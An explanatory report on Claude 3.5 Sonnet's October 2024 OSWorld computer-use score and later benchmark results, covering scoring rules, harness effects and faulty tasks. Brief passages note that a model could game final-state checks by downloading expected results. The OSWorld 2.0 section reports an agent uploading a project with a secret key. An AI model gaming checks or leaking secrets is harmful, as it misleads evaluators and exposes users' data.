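# Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14.9% on OSWorld: the October 2024 computer-use result and what followed

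## The October 2024 test and its result

On 22 October 2024, the AI company Anthropic reported that an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer, from screenshots alone. The next-best system in the screenshot-only category had scored about 7.8%, and people had completed about 72% of the tasks.

"Computer use" here means operating ordinary software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons that a person sees and clicks. The model receives a picture of the screen and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. *Developing a computer use model*, a research post Anthropic published at the launch, contrasts this with earlier practice, in which developers built special tools for a model to use. A model that can operate a GUI can in principle use any program on the machine. Anthropic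 opened computer use to outside developers as a public beta with its launch announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), and warned them that it was still experimental.

### How OSWorld works

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks that run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that testers can reset to a saved state after every attempt. The researchers drew many of the tasks from forums, tutorials and how-to sites, and devised many of the multi-program tasks themselves because they found few examples online. The tasks fall into five categories. The 24 OS tasks involve the operating system itself, including its files, settings and terminal. The 117 Office tasks use the LibreOffice spreadsheet, word processor and slide editor. The 78 Daily tasks use the Chrome browser,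 the VLC media player and the Thunderbird mail program. The 49 Professional tasks use the code editor VS Code and the image editor GIMP. The 101 Workflow tasks require moving between several programs.

An attempt runs as a loop. The model receives the instruction and a view of the screen, and returns an action such as a click at certain pixel coordinates or a key combination. The harness, the software that connects the model to the machine, carries out the action and sends back a new view. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or that the task is impossible, or when it reaches the step limit. Xie and colleagues set the limit at 15 steps, which they considered enough for most tasks.

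Each OSWorld task has a file that specifies its starting state and how the result is checked. In one example from the documentation, the instruction asks for the web page on the screen to be saved as a PDF on the desktop, under the default filename and with no margins. Setup commands open a particular blog post in Chrome before the model starts. The model could then press Ctrl+P, receive a new screenshot showing the print window, choose to save as PDF, open the extra settings, set the margins to none, click Save, pick the desktop as the folder, confirm, and declare the task done. This takes around ten steps if nothing goes wrong, and every misplaced click adds at least one more. The checking script then fetches the file with the expected name from the desktop and compares it with a PDF it makes from the same web address, regardless of how the model produced the file.

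Other scripts read a program's settings file or the browser's stored cookies. For instance, to check that a model has removed Amazon's tracking data, the script inspects the remaining cookies. The benchmark has 134 checking functions, and its scoring rule allows a fraction of a point for a partly finished task.

Thirty of the tasks are impossible on purpose. They ask for features that the software has dropped or never had, as real users sometimes do. Task files for the later, revised edition on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, include a request to switch Chrome's interface to Korean and another to convert a raw image to JPEG in GIMP, both with "infeasible" in place of a normal check. On such a task the model scores by declaring failure, and any other ending earns nothing. (A model that gave up on everything would therefore still collect some points.)

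Testers can also choose what the model sees. In the screenshot-only setting, it receives an image of the screen, by default 1920 by 1080 pixels. In the second setting, it receives the accessibility tree, a text listing of the elements on the screen and their positions, which operating systems maintain for assistive technology. The third setting supplies both. The fourth, Set-of-Mark, uses the tree to draw numbered boxes on the screenshot, so that the model can name a number instead of giving coordinates. The choice matters a good deal because a model with the tree can read a button's position from the text. Xie and colleagues still considered screenshots alone the long-term goal, since some software supports the tree poorly and the listing can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

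### The human baseline and the early scores

For the human figure, Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt every task. The students had basic software skills but hadn't seen the tasks or the programs before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 111.94 seconds, though many tasks took 900 seconds or more. On tasks that took people more than three minutes, the success rate was 49.57%. The same kind of test on 100 tasks from WebArena, an earlier benchmark confined to websites, gave a median time of 35.38 seconds and a success rate of 88%. The OSWorld baseline describes capable newcomers, so someone who works in LibreOffice every day would presumably do better.

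No model came near it. Google's Gemini Pro Vision scored highest from screenshots alone, with 5.80%, followed by Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 with 5.40% and OpenAI's GPT-4V with 5.26%. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, scored 2.42%. The highest score in any setting was 12.24%, from GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree without a screenshot. Adding the tree to the screenshot raised GPT-4V's score from 5.26% to 12.17%, a gain larger than the gap between any two models using screenshots alone.

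Xie and colleagues examined a sample of 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often despite a sound plan. Misclicks led to further problems, such as pop-ups and unrelated windows that the model could not get out of. Claude 3 Opus also produced reasonable plans but made mistakes in carrying them out. For example, it mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C, and treated a double-click as a way to select a file when it opens one.

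### Training and admitted weaknesses

Anthropic trained the model specifically to click accurately. According to its research post, the model uses a screenshot to work out how many pixels across and down to move the cursor, and training it to count pixels accurately was critical. The post gives few other details about the training, which covered only a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor. Anthropic kept the model off the internet throughout for safety reasons. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other programs, and they saw the model retry when it ran into obstacles.

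The post contains no figures for the amount of training and no comparison of versions with and without the pixel work, so outsiders cannot tell how much that work contributed to the result. The 14.9% score is about six times Claude 3 Opus's 2.42%, but the two models differ in many other ways, and Anthropic ran its own test with its own harness.

Anthropic acknowledged that computer use remained slow and often went wrong. In the launch announcement, it said the model had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming, and in the research post, it listed dragging and zooming among the actions the model could not yet attempt. Because the model sees a series of screenshots, it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them. While staff were recording the launch demonstrations, Claude once stopped a long screen recording with a stray click, losing the footage, and another time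 left a coding task partway through and opened photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

### The score by category

The detailed results are in Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the technical document that accompanied the model. Anthropic ran the test twice with the model seeing only screenshots, once with the standard 15 steps and once with up to 50 steps and an optimised prompt. The table gives each success rate, its 95% confidence interval in brackets, and the number of tasks it represents.

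| Category (tasks) | Claude, 15 steps | Solved | Claude, 50 steps | Solved | People | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS (24) | 54.2% (34.3–74.1) | 13 | 41.7% (22.0–61.4) | 10 | 75.00% | 18 |
| Office (117) | 7.7% (2.9–12.5) | 9 | 17.9% (11.0–24.8) | 21 | 71.79% | 84 |
| Daily (78) | 16.7% (8.4–25.0) | 13 | 24.4% (14.9–33.9) | 19 | 70.51% | 55 |
| Professional (49) | 24.5% (12.5–36.5) | 12 | 40.8% (27.0–54.6) | 20 | 73.47% | 36 |
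| Workflow (101) | 7.9% (2.6–13.2) | 8 | 10.9% (4.9–17.0) | 11 | 73.27% | 74 |
| All (369) | 14.9% (11.3–18.5) | 55 | 22.0% (17.8–26.2) | 81 | 72.36% | 267 |

Anthropic published only the percentages. The task counts come from multiplying each percentage by the size of its category as given by Xie and colleagues, and every product is a whole number, allowing for rounding. The percentages also show that Anthropic ran the full set of 369 tasks. Many later testers leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive and score a model on 361, but no whole number of tasks out of 361 rounds to 14.9%. Claude therefore solved 55 of the 369 tasks, while the students solved 267.

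People solved between 70% and 75% of the tasks in each category, but Claude's success rate varied widely. With up to 15 steps per task, it solved more than half of the OS tasks, many of which can be done with a typed command, and fewer than one in twelve of the Office and Workflow tasks. Those two categories make up 218 of the 369 tasks, so they lowered its overall score considerably.

The confidence intervals use the standard formula for a proportion, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.149 and n = 369, the square root is 0.0185. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.6 percentage points and an interval of 11.3% to 18.5%. The interval accounts for sampling error, assuming the 369 tasks are a random sample of a larger pool of similar tasks, but not for faults in the tasks or differences between harnesses. The next-best system's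 score of 7.8% is well below the interval's lower end, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same formula gives very wide intervals for the small categories, so the table can mislead there. With more steps, Claude solved 10 of the 24 OS tasks instead of 13. Its rate fell from 54.2% to 41.7%, but the margin for a category of that size is about 20 points either way.

The overall rise from 55 tasks to 81 is harder to attribute to chance. If the two runs count as independent samples, the difference of 7 points has a standard error of about 2.8. Office gained 12 tasks, Professional 8, Daily 6 and Workflow 3, while OS lost 3, for a net gain of 26. Anthropic suggested that some tasks benefit from more interaction, which is plausible for a spreadsheet job with many small operations. But the longer run also used an optimised prompt, and Anthropic reported no run that changed only the length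 or only the prompt, so the gain can only be attributed to the two together.

A step is a loose unit. In the harness of Xie and colleagues, a single step could hold several lines of code and therefore several clicks. Anthropic's addendum does not specify how much Claude could do in one. At least one press account confused steps with attempts. *Claude Controls Computers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Claude had succeeded at about 15% of tasks "when given 15 attempts", but the 15 steps were the actions available within one attempt.

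### "First" and "next-best"

In the launch announcement, Anthropic called Claude 3.5 Sonnet the "first frontier AI model to offer computer use in public beta". The claim needs every qualifier, because models had operated desktops before. Six months earlier, Xie and colleagues had tested GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude 3 Opus in the same loop of screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The October release was new because the developer of a leading general-purpose model had trained it to use a computer and let outside developers use it.

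Anthropic never named the runner-up, whose score it gave as 7.7% in the research post and 7.8% in the announcement. *Claude Controls Computers* identifies it as Cradle, at about 8%, which fits the 7.81% that Cradle's developers report in *Cradle* (2024). Cradle adds modules to OpenAI's GPT-4o that gather information from the screen and review the agent's actions, without using labels from the accessibility tree. GPT-4o without those modules scored 5.03%.

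Most of Cradle's advantage came from the Professional tasks, where it solved 10 of 49 and plain GPT-4o solved 2. *Cradle* credits the self-review module with spotting tasks that are impossible. *AgentStore* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2024) breaks the results down by program and places all ten successes in GIMP, which has exactly ten impossible tasks. The two sets of ten need not be the same, but the match suggests that a good deal of Cradle's score came from recognizing impossible tasks. Claude's lead over models without such modules was larger than Anthropic claimed, since 14.9% is about 2.6 times the 5.80% of Gemini Pro Vision.

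Other systems had higher scores. Twelve days before Anthropic's launch, *Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported 20.58% on all 369 tasks with GPT-4o as the underlying model, and 20.48% with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet then available. Agent S read the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot. It also searched the web for instructions and kept a memory of earlier attempts, including practice on invented tasks in OSWorld's own starting environments. When Agashe and colleagues removed the web search, success on a sample of 65 tasks fell from 26.15% to 16.80%.

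Two days after the launch, AgentStore reached 23.85%. Jia and colleagues had assembled more than 20 specialised agents and trained a model to assign each task to a suitable one. Some of the agents used typed commands instead of the GUI. The spreadsheet agent, for example, edited files with a Python library. OSWorld's scripts check only the final state, so this method earns the same credit as using a mouse, but Anthropic was testing a different skill.

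XLANG, the research group that maintains the benchmark, now separates such entries on its website into general models, which can do many things besides operate a computer; specialised models, trained only for that; and agentic frameworks, which combine one or more models in a fixed workflow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a general model, while Cradle, Agent S and AgentStore are frameworks. On the day of the launch, Claude had the best published score from screenshots alone, as a general model that Anthropic offered to the public, but it was wrong to call it "best on OSWorld" without that qualifier. Its 50-step result of 22.0% beats Agent S by about five tasks, which is well inside the margin of error.

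## Scores from 2025 to 2026

Three months after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI reported 38.1% on OSWorld for its Computer-Using Agent, a model it had trained to operate a GUI. By August 2026, the best score for a single model on the organisers' list was 86.0%. The two figures come from different kinds of test, so they differ partly for reasons unrelated to the models.

OpenAI reported its figure itself, as Anthropic did with its 14.9%. In such reports, the developer chooses the harness, prompt and step limit. The 86.0% comes from a list that OSWorld's organisers have kept since July 2025, when they released OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of the benchmark. To get onto the list, a developer normally has the organisers run its agent. The organisers also require permission to publish the agent's code, though the model can stay private. A "trusted institution" can instead submit its own monitoring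 data and recordings.

The list does not show whether the organisers ran a model themselves or checked the developer's records. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported 63.3% for its model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and the organisers listed the same score four days later. Repeated runs of one model usually differ by about a point, so the organisers may have checked Moonshot's records without running the model again.

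The organisers' results in the table below come from *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the organisers' workbook as it stood on 7 August 2026, published by the AI company Yutori. Most of the developers' own results come from Steel.dev, a site that collects published scores for AI agents. A dash means that Steel.dev does not record the step budget.

| Date | Model | Benchmark | Step budget | Run by | Score |
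|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OSWorld | 15 / 50 | Anthropic | 14.9% / 22.0% |
| Jan 2025 | Computer-Using Agent | OSWorld | — | OpenAI | 38.1% |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 100 | Anthropic | 61.4% |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | — | Anthropic | 66.3% |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Verified | — | Anthropic | 72.7% |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Verified | — | OpenAI | 75.0% |
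| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 100 | Anthropic | 85.0% |
| Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Verified | — | Alibaba | 86.1% |
| Sep 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Verified | — | Xiaomi | 82.0% |
| Jul 2025 | o3 | Verified | 15 / 50 / 100 | Organisers | 9.1% / 17.2% / 23.0% |
| Jul 2025 | OpenAI computer-use-preview | Verified | 15 / 50 / 100 | Organisers | 26.0% / 31.3% / 30.5% |
| Jul 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 15 / 50 / 100 | Organisers | 27.1% / 35.8% / 35.6% |
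| Jul 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | 15 / 50 / 100 | Organisers | 31.2% / 43.9% / 41.4% |
| Oct 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 15 / 50 / 100 | Organisers | 42.9% / 58.1% / 62.9% |
| Mar 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Verified | 100 | Organisers | 72.1% |
| Apr 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Verified | 100 | Organisers | 73.1% |
| Apr 2026 | Holo3 | Verified | 100 | Organisers | 80.4% |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Verified | 100 | Organisers | 83.4% |
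| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 100 | Organisers | 86.0% |

In the organisers' rows, three successive Claude Sonnet models scored 27.1%, 31.2% and 42.9% with a 15-step limit, the same limit used for the 14.9% result. With a 100-step limit, Claude models' scores rose from 35.6% to 86.0%. The workbook has no 15-step results for Claude models from 2026, so the 15-step series ends with Sonnet 4.5.

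The workbook also has no run of the October 2024 model at any step limit, so that model's scores are still the ones Anthropic reported on the uncorrected tasks. The nearest substitute is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released four months later. It scored 12 points higher than the October model at 15 steps and 14 points higher at 50, but an unknown part of that gain comes from the corrected tasks and a different harness.

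### Passing the human baseline

The earliest claim to have beaten the students' 72.36% came in October 2025, when a developer named TheAGI Company reported 76.26% for its OSAgent. According to Steel.dev, the company trained the agent on OSWorld's own virtual machines by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The organisers' list has no entry for OSAgent.

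On that list, the first result above the baseline is Agent S3's 72.6%, from 11 December 2025. Agent S3 is a framework from the company Simular and a successor to Agent S. It combined Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5, could run code as well as click, and attempted every task ten times before choosing one attempt to submit. With GPT-5 as its main model, choosing from ten attempts raised Agent S3's score from an average of 62.6% on single attempts to 69.9%. The extra attempts require only time and money on a virtual machine that testers can reset, but on a real desktop the first attempt may do something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

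The value of code execution is harder to measure, because the frameworks differ in too many other ways for their scores to isolate it. Anthropic reported 66.3% for Opus 4.5 by itself, and a framework from the automation company UiPath reached 67.1% with the same model without adding code execution. Two frameworks that do add it, Lenovo's HIPPO and the university project VLAA-GUI, reached 74.5% and 76.3%. But Agent S3, which can also run code, averaged only 66.0% with Opus 4.5 on single attempts. HIPPO's result, from 25 February 2026, was the first on the organisers' list to pass the baseline with one attempt per task.

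Among single models from the large developers, Claude Opus 4.6 was the first to pass the baseline, according to its developer. It scored 72.7% in February 2026, about one task above the baseline. GPT-5.4 followed in March with 75.0%. In the organisers' results, Sonnet 4.6 finished about one task short that same month, and two models passed the baseline on 20 April: Kimi K2.6, a general model, and Holo3, which the French developer H Company trained specifically for computer use. Neither ran code or read the accessibility tree. The 20 April date has the strongest evidence and is two days short of eighteen months after Anthropic's announcement.

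A difference of a point or two from the students' score means little, because they attempted the tasks in 2024, before the corrections. The organisers still list that score on the benchmark's website.

### The step budget

Sonnet 4.5 solved 42.9% of the tasks in 15 steps and 62.9% in 100. The higher score is 48 points above the 14.9% Anthropic reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the gap is 28 points when both models have 15 steps.

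Earlier models benefited less from the extra steps. Between 15 and 50 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 8.7 points and Sonnet 4 gained 12.7. Between 50 and 100, 3.7 Sonnet's score stayed flat and Sonnet 4's fell by 2.5 points, or about nine tasks. The drop is probably noise. Most entries on the list come from a single run, and for systems the organisers have run several times, the standard deviation across runs is as high as 2.2 points.

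A longer run helps a model only if it notices when something has gone wrong and finds another way. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved 4.4% of the tasks in 15 steps and 5.0% in 100, a gain of about two tasks from more than six times as many steps. Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.8 points between 50 and 100 steps, possibly because it recovers from more of its mistakes, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

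Agents with the same step budget can also do different amounts of work, because a step is loosely defined. The highest 15-step score on the list is 64.2%, from a framework called GBOX Agent, which is higher than Sonnet 4.5's score with 100 steps.

### The July 2025 revision

The organisers released OSWorld-Verified on 28 July 2025. They describe the repairs only in general terms, as fixes to examples that users had reported as faulty. Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI, ByteDance and Simular were among those that sent feedback or helped with the fixes. Companies whose models are tested are well placed to notice when a checking script rejects a correct answer, but they have less reason to report one that accepts a wrong answer.

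The organisers also changed how people run the test. Support for Amazon's cloud service cut a full evaluation to less than an hour. Testers were formally allowed to leave out the eight Google Drive tasks, which can fail before the model acts because Google's login reacts to a change in the machine's IP address. The organisers asked users of the new edition to compare their results with the new scores, which came from rerunning the models.

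Scores for OpenAI's agent give a rough check on how much the revision mattered. OpenAI's January 2025 figure was 38.1%. On the corrected tasks, the organisers measured 26.0% at 15 steps, 31.3% at 50 and 30.5% at 100, about 7 to 12 points lower. The corrections may have made the benchmark harder, or OpenAI's figure may have been too high.

A third score makes both explanations less likely. Simular's paper on Agent S2, an earlier framework in the same series, reports 32.6% for the January agent at 50 steps on the old tasks, according to Steel.dev. At that budget, the old and new scores are 1.3 points apart, or about five tasks. The 38.1% came from a different step budget, which probably accounts for more of the gap than the task corrections do.

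Even so, the organisers saw no gain for this model between 50 and 100 steps, so a larger step budget is not a complete explanation. They also tested computer-use-preview, a version OpenAI offered to outside developers from March 2025, which may differ from the January agent. Measuring the revision's effect properly would require running the same model in the same harness on both editions.

### The harness

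In June 2026, Anthropic raised its reported score for Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, from 79.6% to 85.4%, although the model had not changed. The earlier figure comes from an Anthropic report, according to Steel.dev. The new one appears in the system card, or technical document, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The 5.8-point difference equals about 21 of the test's 361 tasks.

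Anthropic had changed two things in its harness. The model uses a zoom tool to look at the screen in more detail, and Anthropic fixed a bug in that tool that appeared when the model sent several actions in one batch. It also raised the model's output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, which leaves much more room for reasoning before each action. Because Anthropic reported the two changes together, their separate effects are unknown. The company concluded that it had been underreporting the model's performance.

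The correction matters most for comparisons between generations. Mythos 5 scored 85.0% in the revised harness, 0.4 points below the older model under the same conditions. Compared with the older model's original score of 79.6%, it would have appeared more than five points better. Both revised-harness scores are averages over five runs with a 100-step limit.

Sonnet 4.6's scores differ by a similar amount between testers. The organisers measured 72.1%, just under the human baseline, while Anthropic later reported 78.5% with its revised harness, well above the baseline. The testers' results were closer for other models. Anthropic's average for Sonnet 4.5 was 61.4% and the organisers' result was 62.9%, and for Fable 5 the figures were 85.0% and 86.0%. A gap of two or three points between models from different developers is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the same people tested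 both in the same way.

### Reasoning without computer-use training

Anthropic attributed much of its 2024 result to training the model to click accurately. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model built for long written reasoning, gives some idea of how far a strong general model could get without that training. In runs by OSWorld's organisers, it solved 9.1% of the tasks within 15 steps, 17.2% within 50 and 23.0% within 100.

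Those are low scores for a model as capable as o3. At 15 steps, it did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done on the uncorrected tasks the year before. It also did much worse than OpenAI's own computer-use-preview (26.0%) and UI-TARS-1.5-7B (24.5%), a small model that ByteDance and Tsinghua University had trained for computer use. Extra steps narrowed the gap, but o3 was still behind both models at 100 steps.

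Many of the frameworks divide the work between a planner, which decides what to do next, and a grounder, a second model that finds where on the screen to do it. One such framework pairs o3 with Jedi-7B, a small model trained as a grounder, and reached 42.4% in 15 steps and 51.0% in 100. The 100-step score is more than double what o3 reached alone with the same limit. Simular's Agent S2.5, which also uses o3 and runs no code, reached 56.0% in 100 steps.

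Reasoning ability still made a large difference when another model handled the clicking. The same grounder scored 29.3% in 100 steps when paired with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without o3's long reasoning. That was 22 points lower than with o3. But general reasoning was not enough by itself in mid-2025, because a system also had to act on it accurately. This is consistent with the misclicks that Xie and colleagues had found in most of GPT-4V's failed attempts.

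Specialised training has continued to improve results. Holo3 averaged 80.4% over two runs, eight points above the organisers' figure for Sonnet 4.6, though it is a small model by 2026 standards. Its full name, Holo3-35B-A3B, indicates 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with about 3 billion in use at a time.

### The newest scores

Fable 5's 86.0% is the highest result for a single model in the organisers' workbook of August 2026. The highest for any system is 90.2%, from Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework that runs code. Alibaba reported 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August. The most recent scores in Steel.dev's collection are from 22 September, when Xiaomi reported 82.0% and 80.8% for two MiMo-V2.6 models whose weights anyone can download.

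Developers were still reporting OSWorld-Verified scores in the autumn of 2026, and researchers were still using OSWorld as a reference point. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) compares Opus 5's 83.4% on OSWorld with its result on a new test of the stages within each task.

OSWorld now does little to distinguish the leading models. In Anthropic's June 2026 comparison, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview all scored between 83.4% and 85.4%, a difference of about seven tasks. The organisers had a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, ready that month. Anthropic used it in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI cited it in the launch post for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

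## What the score measures

A model earns credit on OSWorld when the machine ends up in the state that the checking script expects. The GUI skill this requires depends on the task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the tasks when the best scores were near 70%. One of its two reviewers classified all 361 commonly used tasks, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample.

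### What the tasks require

About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window where a user types commands. In one, the model has to force-quit a frozen word processor from the command line. A model working from screenshots still has to open and read the terminal but barely needs to click. In another 30%, a model can replace much of the intended GUI work with typed commands and short Python scripts. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A model can edit the file with a few lines of code instead of working in LibreOffice as a person would.

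Almost half the benchmark, around 160 tasks, therefore needs little or no clicking through menus. Withholding a code tool doesn't stop a model from scripting. The reviewers saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages to build a spreadsheet of contact details, although its harness offered no tool for running code. A model that the organisers list as working without code may still have typed a script into a terminal, because the listing describes the harness. A higher score can come from better scripting as well as better use of the GUI.

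Most of the tasks are also short. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) gives the fewest actions needed for each of the 369 tasks. Two graduate students took the steps from the forum answer or tutorial behind each task, or worked them out themselves if there was none. They checked each other's work and then ran every sequence on the virtual machine to confirm that it passed. Image-editing tasks in GIMP took 2.8 actions on average and spreadsheet tasks 13.2. By Epoch AI's reading of this data, the median task takes six actions, most take fewer than ten, and only 5% take more than 50. One of the longer tasks, marking a set of multiple-choice exams, takes 104.

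Agents were much less direct than the students. Abhyankar and colleagues scored 16 agents on efficiency, crediting each completed task with the students' step count divided by the agent's. An agent that took 12 steps on a task the students did in six earned half a point. Steps spent on failed tasks lowered the total further. The best agent, Agent S2 with Google's Gemini 2.5, had a success rate of 41.4% but an efficiency score of 15.6%, or 9.6% when several actions on one screenshot counted as a single step.

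*OSWorld-Human* summarises this as agents taking 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. Those multiples are 41.4 divided by 15.6 and by 9.6, so they include the penalty for failed tasks and probably overstate the extra steps on tasks the agent finished.

The extra steps take a lot of time. One agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job that Abhyankar and colleagues thought should take a beginner under 30 seconds. Later steps also take longer, because each request to the model includes the history of all the earlier ones. In 23% of the failures of GTA1, a framework that paired o3 with a separate grounder, the planner repeatedly chose the right action while the grounder supplied the wrong coordinates. GTA1 spent 72 of its 100 steps in such loops when asked to make Bing the default search engine. These agents are from 2025, but OSWorld's success rate would not have shown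 the problem in any year, because a slow success gets full credit.

### Ambiguous and faulty tasks

One task requires the model to align "the first textbox" on each of three slides, one to the right, one to the centre and one to the left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several text boxes are grouped into one object, so "the first textbox" could be the whole group or only the top box. The model passes if it aligns the text in the top box, so a model that operates the slide editor well can still fail by guessing differently. One of Epoch AI's reviewers considered that reading a reasonable guess, and the other considered the task hopelessly unclear.

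Epoch AI suggested that ambiguity affects at most 28% of the original tasks, since students completed 72% of them. But the true share could be higher, because students can guess right on an ambiguous task.

The reviewers found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, or roughly 36, a rate they considered normal for AI benchmarks. Some checks are too lax. In one task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user asks to zoom out "a little bit". The script tests only whether the zoom level has fallen, so a model that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. Others are too strict. One instruction asks for hire cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires pickup and return times of noon, which the instruction doesn't mention.

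Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs marked as failures on five web, workplace and desktop benchmarks and found that 23 of them (15.3%) were wrongly marked. Strict checks had rejected valid results in 16 runs, and the other seven had broken tasks. If that rate held for OSWorld, a model scoring 86% would deserve about two points more. Qian audited only failures, so the study does not estimate how many passes were undeserved.

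About 10% of OSWorld tasks also depend on live websites. The script for a hotel search on TripAdvisor looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. The organisers also kept editing after the July 2025 revision, and had changed about another 10% of the instructions by the time of Epoch AI's review. Two scores a year apart therefore come from somewhat different tests, even when both are labelled OSWorld-Verified.

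The scripts check only the final state, so a model could in principle pass by downloading the expected result instead of producing it, since the machines are online and the benchmark's files are public. Epoch AI knew of no model that had done this, but a success rate alone can't rule it out.

Dong assessed the intermediate stages by dividing more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, which a language model judges. Claude Opus 5 met 75.7% of these subgoals, compared with its 83.4% success rate on OSWorld. Some of its runs may have reached the right end state despite missing a stage, but the two percentages measure different things, and the gap could also reflect how strict the judge is.

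### The score for refusing everything

Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are impossible, and the published scoring rule gives an agent credit for declaring them so. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore score 8.1% without clicking on anything. That is slightly more than the 7.8% scored by the next-best screenshot-only system in October 2024, and more than any model scored from screenshots alone in the original tests by Xie and colleagues.

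Anthropic's comparison with the next system is weaker evidence of skill than "double" suggests, because a score near 8% can come from completing tasks, recognising impossible ones, or giving up often. Anthropic's addendum doesn't give the number of impossible tasks among Claude's 55 successes. If none were impossible, Claude completed 55 of the 339 possible tasks, or 16.2%. If all 30 impossible tasks were credited, it completed 25, or 7.4%. The true figure is presumably somewhere between.

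The number of possible tasks Cradle completed is just as uncertain. If its ten successes in GIMP were the ten impossible GIMP tasks, and it recognised no other impossible tasks, it completed about 19 possible ones. Claude could then have completed anywhere from 1.3 to 2.9 times as many possible tasks as Cradle.

The problem shrinks as scores rise. A model that scores 86% passes about 310 of the 361 tasks, and at least 280 of those are feasible.

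### Passing the human baseline

The 72.36% baseline comes from students who were capable but new to the software. A model that scores higher passes more checks than they did, on tasks that mostly take a few minutes, but that doesn't show it is as good or as fast as a regular user. Epoch AI suspects that the students spent many of their slowest attempts learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP.

The comparison also favours the models. Some of the tasks that the students failed were probably broken, so the students would presumably do better on the corrected edition. The students were also seeing the tasks for the first time, whereas the tasks have been public since 2024 and Epoch AI rates the risk that models were trained on them as medium.

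If a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, even a model that did everything properly might score only a little above 90%, depending on how often the faults cause correct work to be marked wrong. The best systems were at 86% to 90% by August 2026, so much of the remaining improvement may depend on guessing what a scoring script accepts.

### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), the organisers' June 2026 successor, contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, some 48 times as long as the original tasks. To file an expenses claim in one of them, the agent has to read the company's guide, find the right amounts among receipts, emails and bank records, and recover the employee's details from an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can settle only by asking another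 language model, which plays the user.

Yuan and colleagues host 31 imitation websites themselves, including email, banking and team chat, so that changes to live sites don't alter the test. Two annotators had to complete each task before it was accepted, and the team checked for both undeserved passes and undeserved failures. The tasks only approximate observed office work, because a small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them after learning the field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself.

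Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, which are used to calculate two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. The best agent at release, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at a cost of about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%, at about $26 per task. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified.

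Full completion is a strict standard. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would finish only about a quarter of its tasks (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). Real failures are far from independent. If they were independent, Opus 4.8, with its average of 54.8%, would finish almost no tasks, so it must do very well on some workflows and badly on others.

Task length accounts for only part of the difficulty. None of the models that Yuan and colleagues compared by task length finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. But even on tasks that take under 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24%.

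Yuan and colleagues found that agents handled individual clicks and commands well but dropped constraints from the instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checking their work. Recovering from or repairing mistakes made up under 7% of their activity. Some agents also did damage. One uploaded a project to a code-sharing site with a secret access key still in it. In the 2024 tests, by contrast, the usual problem was misplaced clicks.

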